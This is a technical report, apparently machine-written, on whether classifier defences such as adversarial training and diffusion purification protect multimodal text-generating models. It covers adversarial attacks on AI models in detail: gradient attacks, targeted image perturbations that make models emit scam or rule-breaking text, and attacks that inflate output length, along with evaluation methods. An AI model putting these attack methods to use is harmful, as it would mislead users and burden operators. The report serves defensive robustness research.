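# Do Defences Built for Image and Point-Cloud Classifiers Protect Multimodal Models That Generate Text?

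## Adversarial attacks, the two main defences, and models that answer in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The idea comes from image classification, where a neural network takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can change the pixels too little for a person to notice and still make the network name the wrong object, often with high confidence. Point-cloud classifiers have the same weakness. A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that traces an object's surface, and small shifts of the points can change the label.

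Researchers have developed two main families of defence, both originally for classifiers. Adversarial training exposes the network to attacked inputs while it learns. Purification leaves the network unchanged and cleans each input before the network processes it. Many newer systems use the same kind of image or point-cloud network as the front end of a language model. These multimodal models take an image or point cloud together with a text prompt and write text, such as captions or answers to questions. Experiments are needed to show whether the older defences protect these models, and the way the attacks, defences and models work gives reasons for doubt.

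### How an attack on a classifier works

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They shifted each colour value in a photograph by about one step on the scale digital images use to store colour, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

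An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can hold is 1/255 of the full range. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any colour value, and researchers write it on the same scale. At ε = 4/255, no value may move by more than four steps. The usual benchmarks for classifiers allow 8/255 on very small images and 4/255 on larger ones.

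Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes matter because their effects add up. A unit in a neural network multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker raises each input value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, every change increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the total increase can be large even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

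For a whole network, the gradient supplies the directions. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to move each pixel to make the loss rise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard way to exploit this after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed how consistently it works. It has four steps:

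1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the edge of the budget, then return to step 2.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

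where x is the clean image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, α the step size, 𝒮 the set of allowed changes, and Π the pull-back in step 4. This version is untargeted: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label and lowers the loss for it instead. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can compute gradients through the model.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand those attacks. This conjecture is the basis for using PGD in both training and testing.

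### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its general form is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights θ that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats with new attacks on the next batch.

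Adversarial training has to use real attacks rather than random noise. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Two networks trained on random noise of the same size did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attacked images reduced the error to 17.9%.

Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Double Visual Defense*. The resulting network also tends to make more mistakes on clean images, and its protection depends on the kind and size of change used in training.

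In the formula, y can be a label or any other target for which one can define a loss, including a sentence.

### Purification

Purification means processing an input before the model sees it, in order to remove an adversarial perturbation. The leading approach uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a two-step method, DiffPure. First, add a moderate amount of random noise to the suspect image $x_a$:

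$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

Here z is random noise, t* sets how much of it to add, and α(t*), which is unrelated to the PGD step size, shrinks as t* grows. The second step is to run the diffusion model backwards from that point until the noise is gone, then pass the result to the classifier.

The noise swamps the perturbation, and the denoiser rebuilds a plausible picture from what remains. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, and that bound grows with the noise. Too little noise therefore leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also destroys the object. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) describe the same trade-off in *TARO*: denoising from heavy noise can lose details a classifier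 needs or drift towards a picture of something else.

This defence is attractive because it is convenient. A defender can place the diffusion model in front of an existing classifier, because the model trains on clean images without reference to any particular attack or classifier.

### How well the defences protect classifiers today

Adversarial training has a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 entries, the newest from 2024. Purification has no equally settled test, partly because a purifier draws fresh noise on every run. A serious attacker has to average gradients over many runs and compute them through both the purifier and the classifier. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that it is designed against a specific defence with full knowledge of it. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou,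 Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several purifiers this way. The table shows these results alongside those of Bunzel and of Wesego and Rooshenas. CIFAR-10 contains very small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand classes.

| Defence | Images and budget | Attack | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% |
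| Best adversarially trained model (Bunzel) | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| DiffPure (Dou and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 200 steps, averaged gradients | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| Newer purifier (Dou and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 200 steps, averaged gradients | 93.11% | 62.13% |
| The same purifier (Dou and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.11% | 75.83% |
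| TARO, two noise levels (Wesego and Rooshenas) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, averaged but approximate gradients | 93.41% | 88.27% |
| TARO, two noise levels (Wesego and Rooshenas) | CIFAR-10, 128 images | AutoAttack, averaged gradients through the full purifier | 90.62% | 71.09% |

Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The best such model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of attacked ImageNet images. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet in Bunzel's comparison with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

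A purifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to test it. When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, they reported up to 5.44 points more accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarial training of the time, but DiffPure falls well behind under the attack that Dou and colleagues used. Their own purifier loses almost 14 points when they replace AutoAttack with that attack, and the TARO purifier loses 17 points when the attacker no longer relies on approximation. Wesego and Rooshenas also tried an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes instead of strictly limiting the change to each pixel. A standard DiffPure set-up classified none of the images correctly, while a version of TARO with an added model of the perturbation kept 90.10% accuracy. That test used only 64 images, repeated three times. A purifier's high score therefore means little if the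 attack was weak, and this applies equally when the purifier processes inputs for a language model.

### From encoder to text

The multimodal models in these studies have three parts. The encoder turns the image or point cloud into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe its content. The projector maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language decoder, which is the language model itself, takes the projected vectors and the user's prompt as one sequence and writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

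LLaVA is the usual test case for images. LLaVA-1.5 joins the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to the language model Vicuna-7B. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the standard training procedure, which first fits the projector on pairs of images and text, then adjusts the projector and decoder together on examples of instructions and answers. Training doesn't change the encoder, so LLaVA inherits any weaknesses CLIP's encoder has.

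PointLLM uses the same design for 3D objects, with Point-BERT as the encoder and Vicuna again as the decoder. *SAR3D* (2024), a paper on generating and describing 3D objects, describes how the encoder and projector turn the points into a series of point tokens, the model joins these to the prompt tokens, and the decoder predicts each next token from all the previous ones. The first stage of training again changes only the projector.

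CLIP was built for matching pictures with text, and it is also a classifier. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions so that a picture and its own caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per candidate, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector lies closest to the image's. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, write the rule as

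$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; \cos\left(z^{\text{image}}, z^{\text{text}}_{c}\right)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and c runs over the candidate classes. CLIP needs no further training for a new set of classes, but it is as fragile as any other undefended classifier. In results that Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compiled, ten steps of PGD at 1/255 cut its accuracy on photographs of food from 83.9% to 0.7%.

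For this comparison, CLIP condenses the whole picture into a single pooled vector. LLaVA's decoder instead uses the vector that CLIP's encoder computes for each square patch of the picture, after it passes through the projector. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24, or 576, vectors.

A defence can protect the pooled vector without protecting the decoder. The classifier labels a dog correctly as long as the pooled vector stays closest to "a photo of a dog", however much the patch vectors have changed. Changes to individual patch vectors may cancel out in the pooling, or lie in directions that the comparison with text ignores, but the decoder receives all of them. For example, the method of Zhang and colleagues cleans CLIP's pooled vector instead of the pixels. It reaches 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255, well above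 the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's data, but it would not help a decoder that reads patch vectors unless someone extended it to the patches. However, the pooled vector and the patch vectors come out of largely the same layers, so training that stabilises one may well stabilise the other, though only experiments can show how much.

### What else changes when the output is text

A model that generates text has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. Vicuna chooses each token from about 32,000, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different outputs of twenty tokens. A classifier with a thousand labels can tolerate a good deal of disturbance, because a shift in the features has no effect until it moves the image into another class. In generated text, a disturbance too small to turn a dog into a cat might still change the dog's colour, the number of dogs or what they are doing. One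 picture also has many correct captions, so damage to the output is a matter of degree.

A classifier in effect answers the same question every time, but the user of a multimodal model can write a prompt asking what a sign says, how many people are in the room, or whether a wound looks infected. Each question depends on different details, and an encoder hardened on object labels was not specifically trained to protect the details that other questions need. Purification can also lose them. A denoiser may keep a street scene recognisable but redraw the lettering on a shop front, which would not affect a classifier's label but would make the answer to a question about the shop's name wrong.

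Generation also proceeds in sequence. Given an image x and a prompt p, the decoder assigns an output of T tokens the probability

$$P_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x, p)$$

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. If an attack changes the first noun from "boat" to "bus", the decoder may go on to describe a road and passengers that are not in the image. This dependence could also help the defender, because a decoder that has started a sensible sentence is somewhat more likely to finish it sensibly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the attack.

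Finally, attackers can pursue more goals against a model that generates text than against a classifier, where they can only aim for a wrong label. Malik and colleagues list making the model describe things that are not there, provoking output that is unsafe or breaks the model's rules, and steering the answer while the text stays fluent and plausible. A defence that lowers the rate of wrong captions may not stop an image that makes the model write abuse or one particular sentence.

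### Three meanings of "the defence transfers"

In this report, a defence transfers if it was designed for classifiers and remains effective in a model that generates text. (A transfer attack, by contrast, is an attack computed on one model and used on another.) Researchers claim transfer for three different procedures, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In the first approach, developers train an encoder adversarially on its own, then use it to replace the original encoder in a multimodal model. This takes little extra training if the projector and decoder can stay as they are, but the new encoder must then produce vectors similar to the original's, or the decoder will not process them correctly. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. The attacker also targets the whole model, including the decoder, which was not part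 of the adversarial training.

In the second, developers reapply the training method. They keep the min-max formula, but the model becomes the full multimodal model, the target becomes the correct text, and the loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to that text. Wang and colleagues do this for LLaVA, using an encoder that they had already trained adversarially from scratch. The method carries over from classifiers, but it may not work as well on a much larger model, and developers have to repeat the training for each new model.

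In the third, the defender puts a cleaning step in front of the model. A purifier takes an image and returns an image, so it can be added to a multimodal model as easily as to a classifier, without any retraining. Simpler operations, such as randomly changing the image at inference time, go in the same place. But a purifier that is easy to add may not protect a multimodal model well. Its developers set the noise level by checking whether a classifier still gets the label right, and a level that works for ten or a thousand labels may remove detail that a caption needs, or leave enough of the perturbation to change a few words.

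## How attacks on text-generating models work and how damage is measured

An attacker can change a multimodal model's text either by disturbing the feature vectors that leave the encoder or by manipulating the probabilities that the decoder assigns to words. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tests both methods on recent models, calls them encoder-based and end-to-end attacks. For short, they are feature attacks and output attacks.

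### Feature attacks

A feature attack compares vectors. Write φ(x) for the encoder's output on image x, and δ for the change the attacker makes. The untargeted version moves the vectors as far as possible from where they started, and the targeted version moves them towards those of another image, $x_{tgt}$:

$$\text{untargeted:}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2 \qquad\quad \text{targeted:}\;\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_{tgt})\|_2^2$$

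In both formulas, the loss depends only on the encoder's output, so working backwards from the loss to the pixels to find the gradient doesn't involve the language model. The attacker doesn't need to load the decoder or know what the user will ask. The attack still affects the text because, in a model like LLaVA, the decoder receives the picture only through the encoder's output vectors. If an altered photograph of a tank produced exactly the same vectors as a photograph of an ambulance, the decoder would treat it as an ambulance whatever the question.

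Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models through their vision encoders alone. The attack needs little compute because the encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, crafting one image took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Their untargeted attack starts from an image with a trace of random noise. Without the noise, the two vectors being compared would be identical, and the gradient of the distance between them would be zero, giving the attack no direction.

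At ε = 0.05 (about 13/255, roughly three times the usual 4/255), the untargeted attack changed the described content in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. The targeted attack, which paired source and target images at random, succeeded much less often, in 41.2% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but the attack may have failed because its search, which ran for only 50 steps, was too weak. The success rate stayed at 1.6% when they quadrupled the perturbation budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a good attack should succeed more often as the budget grows.

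### Output attacks

An output attack uses the loss with which language models train. For a prompt p and a text y of T tokens,

$$L(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x, p)$$

This number is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. As with classifiers, an untargeted attacker sets y to a correct caption or answer and raises the loss, while a targeted attacker sets y to the desired sentence and lowers the loss. The attacker feeds in y itself as the preceding tokens, so a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token. The gradient is then propagated back through the decoder, projector and encoder to the pixels.

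An output attack takes more computation than a feature attack but gives finer control. A feature attack with a target image can only make the model write what it would write in response to some picture, and few pictures would lead a captioning model to produce a particular web address. An output attack can optimise for that address directly. However, the attacker optimises for one prompt, and the image may work less well when the user asks something else.

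The two attacks also test different properties of a defence. A feature attack searches for the largest movement of the vectors, whether or not the decoder is sensitive to movement in that direction. An output attack can find a smaller movement that changes the text more, so an encoder that withstands a feature attack may still fail under an output attack. The output attack is in principle the better test of the text because it optimises the effect on the text directly. However, the search through a large decoder can stall, as it did on Qwen2.5-VL, and the failed search can then be mistaken for a successful defence.

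### From early captioning systems to large models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, made what they believe were the first adversarial examples for neural image captioning. Their target, Show-and-Tell, joined a convolutional image network to a recurrent network that wrote the caption word by word. They ran an output attack that minimised a weighted sum of the attack loss and the size of the change, rather than fixing a budget. In one version the attacker specified the exact caption, and in another only keywords that had to appear somewhere in the caption.

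The attack produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 images, and all three chosen keywords for 96.0%. The target captions were ones the same model had written for other photographs, so it was able to produce them, which makes the task easier than forcing an arbitrary sentence.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether attacks on a classifier carry over to a captioning system. They aimed two standard classifier attacks at the image network alone, and both made it choose the wrong label every time. When they gave the same images to the captioning system, the target object, or a broader category containing it, appeared in only 22.4% of captions for one attack and 34.5% for the other, even though both attacks changed the images more than the captioning attack did. Training the captioner had also adjusted its image network, which may explain part of the gap. Still, images that fooled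 the classifier often failed to produce the target caption, and defences that protect a classifier might likewise fail to protect a captioner.

Large models proved no harder to attack. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, studied OpenFlamingo, which connects CLIP's encoder to a language model of seven billion parameters. They assumed that a third party posts a doctored image and an honest user later shows it to the model, so the change had to be too small to notice. With the change limited to 1/255, the attack made the model write "Please reset your password" in 51.66% of cases, and at 4/255 it succeeded every time. A longer target sentence about side effects after vaccination succeeded in 4.00% of cases at 1/255 and 83.80% at 4/255. Success rates therefore depend heavily on the length and content of the target sentence, which makes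 it hard to compare rates for different sentences.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied what an attacker can do without access to the model's weights. They computed feature attacks on public encoders such as CLIP's, then showed the attacked images to other models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They tried two ways to turn a sentence chosen by the attacker into a target vector. The first encodes the sentence with CLIP's text encoder. The second uses an image generator to make a picture from the sentence, then encodes the picture. In both cases, the attack alters the input image to move its vector towards the target.

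On one version of CLIP, an unrelated photograph scored 0.142 for similarity to the target sentence, and a picture generated from the sentence scored 0.313. Matching the attacked image to that picture brought its score to 0.302, while matching it to the text brought it to 0.570. No ordinary picture of the scene in that test scored nearly as high as 0.570, so that score probably reflects quirks of the encoder as much as meaning, and another model may not share those quirks. Zhao and colleagues give a different reason to distrust text matching, which is that such encoders may treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

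### Making the model write at length

Some attacks on text-generating models have aims with no equivalent in classification. A classifier does about the same amount of computation for every image, whereas a language decoder keeps generating tokens until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* that energy use and response time grow roughly in proportion to output length. An attacker who makes answers longer can therefore raise the operator's costs or slow the service for other users.

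Their main loss is the average probability of the end token over all N positions in the output:

$$L_{\text{end}}(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(\text{end} \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, x+\delta, p)$$

Lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token is often not enough, because an ordinary caption leaves little to add. Gao and colleagues therefore added two losses that move the text away from what the model would usually write. One makes each choice of token less certain, and the other makes the decoder's internal states more varied along the sequence. They minimised a weighted sum of the three losses with PGD. Across four models, the outputs grew 7.87 times longer on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning collection, and 8.56 times longer on ImageNet.

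Later attacks produce even longer outputs. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports an average of 1,020 tokens from a small Qwen2.5-VL model on COCO images, 15.3 times the normal length and 2.6 times what verbose images achieved. In *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Luo, Yuan and Wei (2025) used a feature attack. They searched for a prompt that makes the language model produce very long outputs, then altered the image to move its vectors closer to the prompt's. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this method can draw more than 10,000 tokens from one query. *ChronoPatch* (2026) needs only the model's final responses, not its gradients. It changes a patch covering at most 5% of the picture and beats verbose images in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

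An adversarial image can do damage by making a model write a thousand words about a dog, even if the model still identifies the dog correctly. A classifier's training objective doesn't reward an encoder for preventing this. Standard scores for captions and answers don't measure it directly either, so researchers measure the number of tokens generated, the time taken and the energy used.

### Scoring captions

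For untargeted attacks on captions, the usual measure is CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It breaks each caption into phrases of one to four words and gives each phrase a weight. As *CIDEr* (2014) explains, the weight rises with how often the phrase occurs in the caption and falls with how many images in the collection have captions that use it. "A" counts for almost nothing and "giraffe" for a lot. For phrases of n words, the score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted phrase counts of the candidate c and those of the m human references:

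$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

Here g^n(c) lists the weights of the n-word phrases in c, and the final score averages over n from 1 to 4. The commonly used version, CIDEr-D, also limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions of the wrong length. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted it to make the score harder to game. CIDEr-D multiplies the score by 10, and papers usually multiply it by another 100, so a reported score of 100 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.1, and scores can exceed 100.

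For example, Schlarmann and Hein show a photograph that OpenFlamingo captioned "A herd of horses grazing in a field". After an untargeted attack at 1/255, the caption became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket". Suppose the only human reference is "Horses grazing in a green field". To keep the arithmetic simple, we give weight 1 to every phrase containing a noun, verb or adjective and weight 0 to phrases made only of words like "in" and "a", and we leave out the length penalty.

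The original caption has four words that count (herd, horses, grazing, field). The reference also has four, and they share three, so their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. The caption has six two-word phrases that count, and the reference has four. They share "horses grazing" and "grazing in", so the similarity for two-word phrases is 2/√(6 × 4) = 0.41. The table adds the longer phrases and two invented captions for comparison.

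| Caption | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A herd of horses grazing in a field (before the attack) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket (after) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A herd of cows grazing in a field (invented, wrong animal) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Wild ponies eating grass (invented, acceptable) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

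The score correctly falls from 0.46 to zero under the attack. But the caption with the wrong animal keeps half of the original score, and a reasonable description in different words scores zero. Using several reference captions and realistic weights reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate them. CIDEr therefore works best as an average over hundreds of images. Even then, a model with a respectable score under attack may name the wrong object in many of them.

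Mismatched captions provide a reference point for the bottom of the CIDEr scale. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions so that each went with the wrong photograph, the average score was 3.01. OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on clean COCO images, 9.59 under attack at a budget of 1/255, and 1.69 at 4/255, which is lower than the score for the shuffled captions.

### Scoring answers

Question answering is scored more simply, by accuracy, but the scoring is lenient. Common benchmarks have ten human answers per question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it and partial marks if only one or two did. Several answers can therefore earn marks, so an attack that suppresses one may leave the model giving another.

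A model can also score well on accuracy without using the image. If the answer to half of the yes-or-no questions is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" will get half of them right. VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, has a similar problem. Schlarmann and Hein noticed that one of the ten human answers to a question is often "unanswerable", even when others answer it accurately, so a model that replies "unanswerable" every time because of an attack would still earn some marks. A defended model's accuracy under attack should therefore be compared with its accuracy on a blank image, but few robustness tables include that figure.

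### Scoring targeted attacks

CIDEr is a poor measure of targeted attacks. An irrelevant caption and the exact scam message the attacker wanted get about the same low score when compared with the human captions. Replacing the human captions with the target sentence doesn't help, because every image would then have the same reference, and CIDEr gives little weight to phrases that occur in the references of many images. Researchers instead use the attack success rate, which is usually the share of outputs that contain the target string word for word.

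Exact matching is easy to check, but it gives no credit for outputs that are close to the target. In the 4.2% of cases where the early captioning attack failed, Chen and colleagues found that the caption was still close to the target. When the attack failed to place all three keywords at the stronger settings, the caption still contained about one and a half of them on average. "Sell your shares, the markets are crashing" would mislead a reader as much as the target sentence about stocks, but exact matching would count that output as a successful defence.

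The larger bias in the success rate favours models whose output doesn't depend on the image. A model that wrote "a photo" for every image would have a success rate of zero at any attack budget. Wang and colleagues raised this problem in *Double Visual Defense* and reported both the success rate, to measure harm, and CIDEr, to measure usefulness. They attacked versions of LLaVA with different encoders, using six target strings and ten images for each. TeCoA and FARE are two earlier methods of making CLIP's encoder robust.

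| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 4/255 | CIDEr at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA | 0% | 65.2 | 0% | 54.5 |
| FARE | 0% | 80.4 | 1.7% | 57.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' own encoder | 0% | 121.1 | 1.7% | 103.5 |

Judged by attack success rate, the three robust encoders tie at 4/255 and TeCoA is best at 8/255. Judged by the CIDEr scores of their captions, TeCoA is last among the robust encoders at both budgets, and Wang and colleagues' encoder is far ahead. Wang and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA model resists attacks partly because it ignores the picture when writing captions. Low CIDEr alone can't establish this, because the attack may also have damaged good captions. The TeCoA model scored 94.0 on clean COCO images, so both causes may contribute.

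The samples are also small. The 1.7% in the table is one success in 60 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 60 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing, which avoids the word counting of CIDEr and the rigidity of exact matching. Zini and colleagues asked each attacked model to describe the image in one sentence, then used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to compare that description with another. A targeted attack counted as successful if Granite judged the meanings to be close, and an untargeted attack if it judged them to be different. They prompted Granite to consider the main idea, object or action and to answer only "true" or "false".

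This method handles "ponies" and "horses" well, but the result depends on the judge and the wording of its instructions. A judge that compares only the main idea may miss a wrong number or colour, while a strict one may find differences between two accurate descriptions of the same picture. An untargeted success rate of 99% means much more if the judge finds a difference in 2% of pairs from unattacked images than in 30%, so the test needs that baseline. In this study, the judge belongs to the same family as Granite-Vision, the model with the highest targeted success rate. There is no evidence that this affected the result, but a second judge from a different family would show whether it did.

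Zhao and colleagues used a related measure, the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the model's response and the target sentence. Unlike exact matching, this measure captures partial success, but it has no natural threshold at which an answer becomes harmful.

### How attack strength decides the verdict

Every score above depends on how much effort the attacker put in. The standard tool is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, leaving the number of steps as the main choice. Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of steps in attacks on an undefended OpenFlamingo, using 100 COCO images at 1/255.

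| APGD steps | CIDEr, untargeted attack | Success rate, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

A tester who stopped at ten steps would have concluded that this undefended model was immune to targeted attacks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found the same effect on LLaVA. At 2/255, their targeted attacks succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all cases with 10,000. Success at 500 steps depended on the target sentence. The attack produced an insulting refusal to answer on all 25 test images, but a command to send an email on only 7. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every sentence. Short attacks are therefore most misleading at small perturbation budgets, where defences also look best.

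For untargeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced one long run with a series of shorter ones, the ensemble attack. For captions it works as follows:

1. Take one of the five human captions as the reference and run 100 steps of APGD to make it unlikely. Use half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits and runs faster but rounds more coarsely.
2. Generate a caption from the attacked image and compute its CIDEr score. If the score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on the Flickr30k collection, count the image as broken and stop attacking it.
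3. Repeat with the other human captions on the images that survive.
4. For any image still standing, take the reference that produced the lowest score, start from the perturbation already found for it, and attack again in single precision, with 32-bit numbers.

For question answering, the attack uses the five most frequent human answers and stops only when the score reaches zero. It then adds targeted attacks designed to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are almost never correct and so lose the model its marks.

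Using several references fixes a weakness in the older attack. If an attacker only makes "horses grazing in a field" unlikely, the model can still write another good caption and score well. Dropping the easy images leaves more time for the hard ones. On the same 200 samples per task, the ensemble was much stronger than the older single attack and took 40 minutes on average, compared with more than five hours.

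The difference appears mostly in defended models. In the table's OpenFlamingo rows, the single attack is the older one from Schlarmann and Hein. In the LLaVA rows, it is a 100-step APGD run with one reference, which Malik and colleagues compared with the ensemble. AdvXLCLIP-H is an encoder trained adversarially on a very large collection of images with text.

| Model and encoder | Task and budget | Single attack | Ensemble attack |
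|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | COCO, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE | COCO, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA, original CLIP | COCO, 8/255 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| LLaVA, FARE | COCO, 8/255 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| LLaVA, AdvXLCLIP-H | COCO, 8/255 | 87.79 | 57.23 |
| LLaVA, original CLIP | VQAv2 questions, 8/255 | 26.34% | 0% |

The original CLIP encoder offers no protection against either attack on captions. FARE's score is more than 60% lower under the stronger attack than under the weaker one, while AdvXLCLIP-H's is only about a third lower. A weak test therefore exaggerates the benefit of a defence and can hide differences between defences.

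The choice of attack can even reverse which encoder appears more robust. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, LLaVA's accuracy under the single attack at 8/255 was 6.52% with the original CLIP encoder and 5.0% with an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. Under the ensemble attack, accuracy fell to zero with the original encoder and 1.20% with the classifier. The single attack's results had already suggested a problem, because accuracy with the original encoder was slightly higher at 8/255 than at 4/255, where it was 6.2%, although a larger budget should only help the attacker.

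The ensemble stops attacking a COCO caption once the score drops below 10, so small differences between models near the bottom of the scale mean little. It also tries only to make the output match the reference text less closely, so a good result doesn't show that a model can resist attacks meant to make it produce a scam message or a thousand-word answer. As with classifiers, the ensemble tests a purifier fairly only if the gradients it uses also pass through the purifier.

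## What mathematical guarantees survive the step from labels to text

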